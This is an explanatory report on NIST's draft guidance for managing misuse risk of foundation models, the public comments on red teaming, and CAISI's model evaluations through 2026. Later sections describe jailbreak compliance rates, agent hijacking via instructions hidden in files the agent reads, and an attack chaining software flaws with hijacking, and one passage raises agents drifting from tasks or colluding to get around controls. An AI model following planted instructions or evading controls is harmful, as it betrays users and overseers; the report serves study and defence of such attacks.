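### What the leading developers wanted

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes how the company used red teaming. OpenAI gave outside experts access to its models at several stages, before and after adding safeguards, so that their findings could shape the safeguards and help managers decide whether to release a feature.

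OpenAI also warned NIST that red teaming alone cannot establish how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. The company uses red-team findings as "seeds" for a larger test, in which experts label examples of a problem and OpenAI checks later models against the labelled set. This would be one way to follow the Profile's advice to quantify bias through red teaming.

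The letters from Anthropic, Google and Meta were more general, judging by a February 2024 Axios summary. Anthropic wanted NIST to spend its "limited resources" on a standard benchmark for generative AI. Google asked for a general roadmap that fit international standards, and Meta wanted NIST to fill gaps and otherwise rely on standards work already under way. Anthropic's request is compatible with OpenAI's approach, since red teams could supply the questions for a benchmark.

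The closest thing to a joint position on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 came from the Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It praised the draft's acknowledgment that the science was immature and asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to distinguish more clearly between a model and the system built on it.

The forum also worried about disclosure. The first draft recommended describing each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The forum replied that such detail could help attackers, and that published questions could end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. It suggested publishing only some of the prompts. This compromise is sensible for a benchmark but works less well for a red-team report with only one successful method.

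### A red-teaming guide without a procedure

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, pointed out that Executive Order 14110 had called for procedures for red-teaming tests, but that the first draft gave no specific guidance on how to conduct them. It asked NIST to explain how the draft related to the order.

The complaint was largely justified, because a developer that read Practice 4.2 would still have had to decide how many testers to hire, what to tell them and when to stop. NIST could have included one worked example for a chatbot and another for a model that writes computer viruses, even if no single procedure suits both.

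Some of the missing instructions came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society. In their joint letter of 2024, CDT and Data & Society proposed three additions to the advice on red teaming:

- Include subject matter experts, and define expertise broadly. Specialists in complex cyberattacks may neglect simple phishing, and biologists may not think of disinformation about an outbreak.
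- Teach the team known ways to get around safeguards. People with no special skill can use these methods once someone has published them. Written instructions are the cheapest way to teach them, but probably produce weaker attackers than adding an expert to the team.
- Let the team attack the model in a realistic setting, with the same filters, tools and scaffolding that it will have in use.

The second addition matters most for a team like the lab assistant's, because a chemist who has never seen a jailbreak might take the first refusal as final.

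Practice 4.2 of the second draft partly covers expertise and realistic settings, but it is still not a procedure. NIST does not mention red teaming in its summary of the main changes, although it describes the new appendix on measurement as a way to make the guidelines "more actionable".

This complaint reflected a disagreement about how much NIST could ask of developers when the science was so new. The same disagreement led SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, to ask NIST to label practices without technical guidance "aspirational". The AI Alliance similarly asked NIST to recommend research into safety protocols instead of expecting developers to apply protocols that did not exist.

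Civil society groups agreed about the science but drew a different conclusion. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) calls AI safety methods contested and scientifically unproven, and says NIST should build a consensus on better ones. In their later letter, CDT and Data & Society treated uncertainty as a reason for more scrutiny. They wrote that a company's own staff have strong incentives to interpret ambiguous results in ways that downplay the risk, so developers should consult outside experts and the communities most likely to be harmed.

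SIIA's "aspirational" label would have described the methods accurately but could have weakened the goals. Judging whether safeguards work is among the most uncertain practices, and a developer that saw it labeled "aspirational" might reasonably have left it until last. NIST could have marked a method as unproven while still expecting developers to do their best with it.

### Whether the first draft was fair to open models

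Critics of the first draft objected most often to its treatment of open-weight models. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from the technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) called the guidance "inherently hostile" to them. In the draft, NIST told developers to increase access to a model only when they had adequately managed the misuse risk. Its list of possible safeguards included limiting who could use a model and returning to an earlier version after misuse, neither of which a developer can do after publishing the model's weights.

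Jung contrasted the draft with a report from another agency in the Department of Commerce, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Four days after the first draft appeared, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended comparing the extra risks of open models with their extra benefits. Jung wanted NIST to do the same, preferably in separate guides for open and closed models.

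Others shared the complaint. In a comment on the Mercatus Center's website (2024), one of the center's research fellows described open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought" in the draft. Mozilla thought the draft was mainly about closed models from big technology companies. The Center for Data Innovation also asked for guidelines suited to both open and closed models in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

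The AI Alliance made the best argument for openness as a safety measure. It argued that anyone can examine an open model for weaknesses, including those that closed models share, and that a broad range of models keeps a few companies from controlling the market. It still wanted the guidance to recommend that developers of open models red-team them for misuse and fine-tune them before release, then provide safety tools and bounties. Meta (2024), which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had made a related case to NTIA that March. It wrote that it was "not dogmatic" about openness and had sometimes decided against releasing a tool because the risks were too high.

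The argument for treating open models more strictly is that a developer cannot recall one if a red team later finds a serious flaw. CDT and Data & Society, who favoured weighing the benefits of open models, acknowledged that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, sometimes without meaning to. They said research on safeguards that resist modification was still at an early stage.

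Jung was right that several of the practices made no sense for open models, but he exaggerated how one-sided the draft was. He wrote that it mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a footnote, while CDT and Data & Society thanked the institute for raising benefits "in several places". The draft also recommended that developers estimate how much more a model would help an attacker than other available resources would. The Frontier Model Forum quoted that passage approvingly and asked only that NIST call the idea marginal risk.

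### What to compare a model with

Almost everyone who wrote about marginal risk supported using it, but they did not all mean the same comparison. In its study of biological threats, OpenAI had compared using GPT-4 with working without AI. It randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet and their own knowledge, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. It found "at most a mild uplift" from the model, too small to be conclusive. NTIA, as Jung describes it, compares open models with either closed models or other technology. Researchers at Princeton's CITP would also include every model already released in the comparison.

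Whether a model looks dangerous can depend on what it is compared with. In an invented example, 10% of beginners can complete a hazardous laboratory step with a search engine, 18% with the best model already free to download, and 20% with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points over the search engine, which is OpenAI's comparison, and two over the existing model, which is CITP's.

CITP's comparison is the better guide to a single release, because people would still have the old model if the new one were withheld. But it can miss a steady increase across releases. If each of five releases adds two percentage points and every developer's limit is three, beginners' success rate rises from 10% to 20% without any developer exceeding its limit. A developer could avoid this by reporting the increase over both the newest free model and a fixed baseline such as web search.

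CITP thought even a low marginal risk called for some action, and it suggested alternatives to delaying the release, such as helping likely targets defend themselves. It also warned that a developer can underestimate a model by looking only at its built-in ability, because running an existing model for longer or adding task-specific software might help an attacker as much as a new generation of models would.

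The Frontier Model Forum noted that marginal risk is also the wrong measure for some harms. If the lab assistant rates CVs unfairly, the fact that an older product was just as unfair does not excuse it.

NIST lists marginal risk and open models among the main changes in its second draft. It says it "further clarified" the importance of marginal risk, which implies that the idea was there from the start. It also says it revised the guidelines so that open developers could apply them proportionately, but it did not publish separate guides. NIST added "if necessary" to the title of Objective 3, on theft. The AI Alliance had asked it to make clear that confidentiality matters only for proprietary models.

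The AI Alliance claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This may be true, but at least five other commenters had also asked for a clearer or stronger approach to marginal risk, and NIST did not credit any particular letter in its announcement. The Center for AI Policy was more careful in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), saying that several changes were "aligned with" its earlier feedback.

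### Who should do the work

The Chamber of Commerce said the first draft's focus on initial developers put "unrealistic responsibilities" on them, and SIIA contrasted the draft with the broader Profile. The AI Alliance argued that the same ability can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. For example, summarising threats from a terrorist organisation carries much more risk than summarising a restaurant's lunch menu. The alliance wrote that a developer cannot foresee every use and should not have to "micromanage" the businesses that build on its model.

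The lab assistant example supports part of this argument, since the developer may never have tested the ordering system that the supplier added. OpenAI had made a similar point to NIST in February, saying it expected companies building on its models to do their own red teaming for the conditions they would face. It said this was one reason it published its findings.

Only the developer can test the model without safeguards or change how it is trained, and a flaw the developer leaves in place reaches every product built on the model. If each company handled the risks it is best placed to handle, the developer would still do most of the work on weapons and cyberattack risks. CDT and Data & Society therefore wanted developers to warn the companies that use their models how easily safeguards fail after changes to the model, and to give them tools for further tests. They cited guides and tools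 that Meta and Google had already released with their open models.

CITP argued that many of the best defences belong in the systems an attack would hit, such as a social network or the software that runs critical infrastructure. It suggested that a developer could let the maintainers of that software use a new model before its release, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. This would help even if the red team had missed something, because the fixes would not depend on the model's refusals.

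NIST's summary of the second draft lists new advice for the rest of the supply chain as one of the main changes. In its own 2025 comments, CDT called the draft a "marked improvement" and praised the new recommendations for other companies as clear and practical. It wanted more of them, including one encouraging platforms that host models to set documentation norms. NIST kept its seven objectives in order, although IAPS had asked it to rearrange them to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to incident analysis.

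The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, expected AI agents to make responsibility harder to assign, because when several agents act on one another's results, the outcome is less closely tied to what the original company intended. It also suggested treating a model as a possible insider threat, because an agent with legitimate access might drift from its task or work with other agents to get around controls. CITP and the Center for Data Innovation had brought up agents or networks of agents in 2024. NIST did not mention agents in its list of key updates.

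The institute in Oakland also drafted a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would keep checking how well they detect and stop misuse, including cases they missed at first. Those cases would be especially useful to a red team because each one involves a method that worked on the real product.

### When voluntary advice becomes an obligation

Both drafts are voluntary, but SIIA doubted that they would stay that way in practice. It noted that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, citing Colorado's AI act, and argued that NIST should draft each practice as if a regulator might one day require it. SIIA feared that people would expect "managing risk" to mean reducing the chance of harm to zero, which no developer could do, least of all developers of open models. It also warned that companies might delay or withhold models if published details of their risk management exposed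 them to lawsuits.

This is a fair reason to word the guidance carefully, but a weaker reason to ask less of developers. The first draft let each organisation set its limit according to its own risk tolerance, a standard SIIA itself called "subjective". A law that copied this practice would have held each company to a limit the company had chosen.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Comments to NIST on Managing the Risks of Misuse* (2024) calls for strong incentives and accountability mechanisms so that companies will follow the guidance faithfully. The Institute for Security and Technology thought companies already had good reasons to follow it, including government contracts, investors and the risk of litigation. It cited a finding by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had doubled the profit impact of their AI work compared with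 those without one. That comparison cannot show that responsible practices caused the profits, since well-managed companies may be better at both.

NIST could not settle this dispute, because it does not control what legislators do with its advice. SIIA had objected to the first draft's condition that developers release models "only" after adequately managing the risk. CDT and Data & Society had a similar concern, so NIST's removal of "only" was not necessarily a concession to industry. They worried that developers would read the first draft as forbidding the release of any model with a risk they could not reduce, even if the model's benefits clearly outweighed that risk.

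But they did not want to leave the decision entirely to the company. A developer can exaggerate benefits as easily as it can play down risks, so they asked NIST to have developers document how they weighed the two. In 2025, CDT welcomed the second draft's fuller guidance on weighing benefits.

### Misuse, bias and everyday harm

CDT and Data & Society called the first draft's exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination a significant failure that could lead developers to care less about harm to marginalised groups.

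Their most persuasive point was that people can use a model to discriminate on purpose. For example, a laboratory manager could instruct an AI lab assistant to mark down every application from a woman. This fits the draft's general definition of misuse because the manager is deliberately using the model to cause harm, but a red team working from the draft's list of dangers would probably not test for it.

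They also argued that bias affects the harms the draft does cover. According to a 2019 estimate, 96% of deepfake videos online depicted people intimately without their consent, and such abuse falls disproportionately on women and LGBTQ+ people. Safeguards can add to the problem, because automated filters often remove images of LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate. A red team that measured only how many abusive images got past a filter would not notice how many harmless images the filter blocked or who was in them.

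EPIC made a similar case for privacy and asked that red teams under Practice 4.2 test for weaknesses in data protection. Attackers can sometimes infer sensitive details about a person from a model's answers, and because such an attack is deliberate, the request fits the draft well. EPIC's broader claim that bias risks are misuse risks is less convincing. Some attackers exploit bias, but a model can also treat people unfairly when nobody is attacking it, and a team that imitates attackers is poorly suited to detecting this.

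The argument for a narrow guide is that it can cover misuse in depth. Advice on weapons and cyberattacks has to address threat actors, proxy tasks and secrecy, which are of little use in dealing with unfair CV ratings, and the Profile already covers bias. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepts the focus on malicious actors but asks for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

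NIST kept the narrow scope in the second draft and added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. CDT no longer asked NIST to cover bias. It wrote that one document could not practically cover every risk, and thanked NIST for stating the limits more clearly. It still insisted that developers should use the Profile and the Risk Management Framework for the harms left out. It also asked NIST to seek independent experts from more disciplines, including social scientists who study how criminals behave, and to protect users' privacy when developers monitor for misuse. To protect privacy, CDT recommended methods that show a developer only anonymous, combined data about what people ask. Such methods could reveal that a new attack is spreading, but the developer might need to look more closely at individual conversations to learn how the attack works and give it to the next red team.

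## What happened to the documents after the institute became CAISI

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the second draft. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology dated its comments on the draft 14 March, more than seven weeks after the revocation and one day before the comment deadline.

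NIST continued to collect comments. It updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February and kept the March deadline. The official notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, has the number of the revoked order in its title.

The revocation affected NIST AI 800-1 more than the Risk Management Framework or the Profile. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) cites a statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as its mandate. The Profile, a companion to the framework, was already final. NIST AI 800-1 was unfinished, and the order it cited as its basis had been revoked. NIST could still complete it as voluntary guidance but was no longer instructed to do so.

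### From safety institute to standards centre

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, had overseen both drafts. She left in February 2025, before most of the comment period had passed. News outlets reported that month that NIST planned to dismiss several hundred probationary employees, which caused worry at the institute because it was new and had many recent hires.

In March, WIRED reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from the partners, and it added the aim of reducing "ideological bias".

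Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems, and gave it these tasks among others:

- develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, together with the rest of NIST
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate abilities that could threaten national security
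- concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors
- oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the government considers unnecessary.

The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 fits Lutnick's list well because it has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The Profile covers much that Lutnick did not mention, such as stereotypes, environmental costs and people's reliance on chatbots. In June 2025, it was therefore reasonable to expect the new centre to take up the misuse guide rather than the Profile.

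### The Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST remove all mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. NIST (2026) listed this among its tasks under the plan in slides from March 2026.

According to the same slides, the White House plan also called for NIST to develop the science of evaluating AI models, build national security evaluations, and write guidelines for federal agencies that test their own AI systems. NIST was also to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to create technical standards for high-security data centres. The centre has since done some of the testing.

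### A second new name

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same duties Lutnick listed, now applied to "SI systems".

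The change from "AI" to "SI" ("Super Intelligence") can make NIST's guidance harder to find, because a search for "AI" can now miss the agency's newest drafts. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Homeland Security Secretary correcting a reporter's "AI" to "SI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

A change in who runs the centre matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

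A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre did put out a new draft for comment on 24 November. But to finish guidance, someone has to read the comments, settle disputes and approve a final text, and a small office without a permanent head is badly placed to do that for a document it inherited.

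### Where the documents stand in December 2026

| Document | Latest version | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | In force as voluntary guidance; NIST is revising it |
| The Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final version, July 2024 | In force as voluntary guidance; no sign of a revised edition |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Apparently left as a draft |

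NIST has been slow to revise the framework. *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on it, stated in June 2026 that version 1.0 was under revision, almost a year after the Action Plan. The page listed the July 2024 Profile and no later edition. It also announced a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for another profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, so NIST is still building on the framework while revising it.

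NIST had not changed the framework's title to use the new term by the autumn. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page last edited on 30 September 2026, has the new term as its heading and the "AI Risk Management Framework" directly below. As of December 2025, NIST's publication record for the Profile still described the document as written "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order", eleven months after the order was revoked.

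The evidence for NIST AI 800-1 is less direct. In March 2026, a year after comments closed, NIST's website still listed it as a second public draft. The newest entries in NIST's list of the centre's publications are from late November. They include a guide to handling incidents during training and an evaluation of a Chinese model, but no final version of the misuse guide. This suggests that NIST has neither finished nor formally withdrawn the document.

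Meanwhile the centre moved on to other subjects. It issued a draft with the next number in the series, NIST AI 800-2, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It then issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The uplift draft shares a subject with Objective 4 of the misuse guide, but it would not replace the guide's advice on attacking safeguards, planning for threat actors or deciding whether to release a model.

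The document numbers are weak evidence that NIST has given up on the misuse guide, NIST AI 800-1. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning systems as SP 2400-102, and the previous edition of that report was NIST AI 100-2. If NIST is converting its other old numbers in the same way, the misuse guide would have become SP 2400-801, but the uplift draft now has that number. NIST may instead have simply restarted its numbering.

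Developers can follow the second draft as easily as before, because it was always voluntary and remains free to read. But a customer who wants to write the guidance into a contract can cite only a draft, which NIST could change or drop. NIST has not published a revision that answers the 2025 comments, including CDT's requests for independent experts from more disciplines and for more privacy in monitoring. The appendices also describe the models of January 2025, when the dangers to test for were smaller than they are now.

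The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot compare the framework with either NIST document.

### What the Action Plan's deletions would change

The plan's instruction applies to the framework and does not mention the Profile or NIST AI 800-1. It would still affect the Profile indirectly, because each of the Profile's suggested actions is listed under one of the framework's subcategories. If NIST rewrites a subcategory, the actions under it are no longer tied to the outcome they were meant to support.

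How much text NIST would remove depends on how literally it reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary does not contain the terms "misinformation", "climate change" or "diversity, equity and inclusion", so a literal reading would leave it unchanged. But in the summary NIST warns of risks to "the environment, and the planet", discusses sustainability, and notes that AI systems can make "inequitable" outcomes worse. Removing those themes would require rewriting several paragraphs.

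The table shows how each reading would apply to the advice on red teaming and to related parts of the Profile if NIST carried the changes over from the framework.

| Advice | Literal deletion | Broad deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse teams and representative participants (MP-1.2-001, MP-1.2-002) | Loses its references to demographic diversity; keeps professions and expertise | Could disappear |
| Choosing relevant groups in advance (MS-1.3-001) | Loses one of its examples | Keeps experts and experienced users |
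| Red teaming for bias (MS-2.11-002) | Unchanged | Could disappear |
| Information integrity, as a risk | Loses misinformation; keeps deepfakes and the origin of content | Could shrink to fraud and forgery |
| Environmental impacts, as a risk | Loses any mention of climate | Could disappear |
| Red teaming for security and privacy (MS-2.7-007, MS-2.10-001) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Testers who did not build the model (MS-1.3-003) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
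| Recording and using the results (MS-2.8-002, MS-4.2-005) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Red-teaming safeguards (Practice 4.2 of the second draft) | Unchanged | Could lose "diversity of perspectives" |

The text in the first row is the most likely to change because the framework mentions diversity explicitly. Subcategory Map 1.2 calls for the people who establish a system's context to "reflect demographic diversity", and a heading under Govern refers to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could hardly carry out the instruction without changing both.

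NIST would probably keep the material on deepfakes even in a broad edit, because the Action Plan also recommended that it consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its evaluation programme for deepfake detection, into a formal guideline. A red team could still test whether a system will fake a politician's voice, though NIST might classify the test under fraud instead of misinformation.

The lab assistant's red team would stay mostly the same, keeping the chemist, the security specialist and the rules on independence and records. The judging of answers would suffer, which is where the evidence for including members of affected groups is strongest. Language testing would suffer too if an organisation took the missing words to mean that it need not recruit beyond its own staff. Developers would still have good reason to test in several languages after what testers found in Llama at CAMLIS,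 and could justify it on security grounds without mentioning diversity.

### How the Profile gained legal force in Texas

The Profile is voluntary, but Texas attached consequences to it in House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, discriminating unlawfully against a protected group, or producing sexual images of children. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give the company notice and 60 days to cure the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000.

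Under the act, a defendant is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation itself through feedback from people who believe a violation has occurred, through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", by following guidelines from state agencies, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

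Suppose a laboratory in Houston uses the lab assistant to rate job applications, and one of its managers has instructed the system to mark down women. That is intentional discrimination. How the laboratory finds out decides what it has to prove:

1. A red team runs matched CVs through the assistant, as in MS-2.11-002, and sees that women's scores are lower. It traces the gap to the manager's instruction. The laboratory can rely on the testing route, and need not show that it follows the Profile.
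2. An employee in personnel notices the pattern during a routine audit. This is an internal review, so the laboratory also has to show substantial compliance with the Profile or a comparable framework.
3. The attorney general sues the supplier that sold the assistant. The supplier can answer that another person used its system in a prohibited way, and does not need either of the other routes.

The Profile's records become valuable in the second case, where the laboratory has to show that it complied with a long list of suggestions, some of which will not apply to it. Merely having downloaded the Profile would be weak evidence of compliance. In a sensible file, the laboratory would state which actions it considered relevant and why it left out the rest. It would also include the instructions it gave its testers, the results, and proof that someone used those results in a decision.

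Texas does not define "red-team testing", so a company might argue in court that an afternoon of casual prompting was enough, which is the looseness that Feffer and colleagues criticised. Courts will also have to decide whether a company "discovers" a violation if it starts testing only after the attorney general's letter arrives. The defence is strongest for a company that can show a test plan dated before any complaint.

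Because the Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, the defence changes whenever NIST revises the document. If NIST removed bias testing, Texas companies could substantially comply without it, even though the Texas legislature had not voted for the change. Retitling the Profile would raise a smaller question, because the statute names it by its full title. A court would probably accept a document that NIST identified as the Profile's successor, even if the new title used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

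The Texas act names the Profile but not NIST AI 800-1. A company could try to present NIST AI 800-1 as another recognised framework, but an unfinished draft would be a poor choice when the Profile and international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are available.

### Colorado and the pressure on state laws

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk AI for decisions such as hiring to have a risk management programme, and made NIST's framework one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. It also gave a defence to a company that discovered and fixed a violation through feedback, internal review, or adversarial testing and red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms. To use this defence, the company also had to comply with the framework or a similar standard.

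That was stricter than the Texas defence, because testing alone would not have been enough. It also brought NIST's terms into law, including its two senses of "red teaming", and a company accused of discrimination would have needed the broader sense.

Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and efforts to narrow or replace it continued after that. The 2024 text may no longer describe a company's duties, so a company should check the current statute before relying on the defence.

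The federal government first used funding to put pressure on state AI laws, with an Action Plan that opposed sending AI-related federal funds to states with "burdensome AI regulations" but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws", as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too onerous. The order singled out Colorado's law on the ground that its rules against algorithmic discrimination could lead AI models to give false answers.

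An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump's order left both states' provisions intact. The White House attacked Colorado's law for treating unequal results as sufficient proof of discrimination. Texas is a less likely target because its act does not do this and mostly punishes intentional wrongdoing. If a court struck down either law, the Profile would lose a legal use but remain the same voluntary document.

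The federal government has tried to discourage states from regulating AI, yet some states decide whether a company was careful by using guidance that NIST, a federal agency, wrote and is now revising.

### A retreat from safety, or a narrower job

The administration's statements support the view that it has retreated from AI safety. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". When Lutnick announced the new name in June, he said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and that standards would no longer limit innovators. ABC News raises a separate concern about independence, because staff who assess new models now report to the White House. A president who wants a model released, or wants to punish its developer, could go directly to the people testing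 it.

Lutnick also presented the centre as a place to test commercial systems against national security standards, focusing on demonstrable risks. This supports the other reading, on which the government has kept the measurable part of the old institute's work and dropped subjects on which the public disagrees. The centre's output since then gives this reading some support, because it has continued to evaluate models and write guidance on benchmarks, uplift and incidents. An official hostile to all safety work would have had little reason to allow that.

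A narrower mission explains the threat to the Profile's advice on diversity and misinformation quite well, but not what happened to NIST AI 800-1. That draft deals with weapons and cyberattacks, had been through two rounds of public comment and needed only a final revision. The cause could be a lack of staff, or a preference for testing models over telling companies how to manage them. The second would be more worrying for red teaming, because developers can use guidance on measuring uplift to estimate how dangerous a model might be, but only the misuse guide connected that result to a decision about release.

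## How CAISI has tested models since 2025

CAISI has not finished the guide to managing misuse risk, but it has kept testing models. These tests are the best evidence of which ideas from the drafts CAISI still uses, because it now does some of the work it once advised developers to arrange.

### Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and its British counterpart had attacked their systems. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

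This exercise combined conventional hacking with an attack on the AI itself, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* had recommended. Chatbot testers might have missed the software flaws, and ordinary penetration testers might not have thought of hijacking the agent.

Anthropic gave the government teams versions of its system with different levels of protection, including none, and let them see the scores its filters produced. Practice 4.2 of the second draft suggests this kind of extra access to make up for a red team's limited time. Anthropic wrote that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking the attack.

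Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to publicise problems they had already fixed. Neither includes the number of other attacks the testers tried, so the accounts are better evidence that outside testing finds flaws than that the repaired systems are safe.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released.

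Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. These arrangements partly make up for developers' lack of weapons experts.

Tests without safeguards fall under Practice 4.1. NIST does not specify how often CAISI also attacks the version customers will use. The announcement also omits how long testers get and what happens if they find something dangerous just before a launch.

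Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding up AI. The agreements are good evidence against the simplest version of that prediction. But according to Transformer's commentary *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements the same month without explaining why.

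### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best |
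| Cost | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as US frontier models |
| Politics | DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions |

CAISI also tested refusals. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Of the published results, this is the closest to Practice 4.2 because it measures how well safeguards hold up under attack. It is still a weaker test than red teaming because the evaluators applied a known technique, and a red team free to adapt might have raised the US figure well above 8%.

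The results on politics are close to the information integrity risk in the Profile, and fit neither of the misuse-risk drafts. The test covered only one government's narratives, which the Action Plan had directed NIST to look for. A test designed to protect users in general would also check whether American models give misleading answers about American politics.

In a later evaluation, of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best US models were roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. NIST lists the hardware, the model settings and the limit on how much text a model could process in each task. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test. This addresses the suspicion that CAISI, a US agency told to promote American AI, might have set up a Chinese rival's model to do poorly.

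CAISI used a standard software agent for multi-step tasks. That makes comparisons between models fairer but falls short of the second draft's standard for drawing out a model's full ability. A criminal who built better tools for DeepSeek V4 could get more out of it than CAISI did, so the eight-month gap describes the models' relative ability under the same conditions, not the most harm either could do.

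### Hijacking AI agents

CAISI's work on AI agents goes furthest beyond the drafts. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as the files the lab assistant searches.

The centre's first experiments date from January 2025, when it was still US AISI. Its staff took an existing set of tests and had a red team develop new attacks against an agent using a version of Anthropic's Claude. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81% of the time. One lesson NIST draws is that evaluations have to adapt, because red teaming can reveal weaknesses in systems that withstand known attacks.

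Another lesson was to try each attack more than once. With 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. The lower figure suggests that attacks nearly always failed on some tasks and succeeded easily on others, which is why NIST also recommends examining results for each task. The lab assistant's supplier would learn very little from an average if the agent reliably refused to delete files but usually agreed to send them to strangers.

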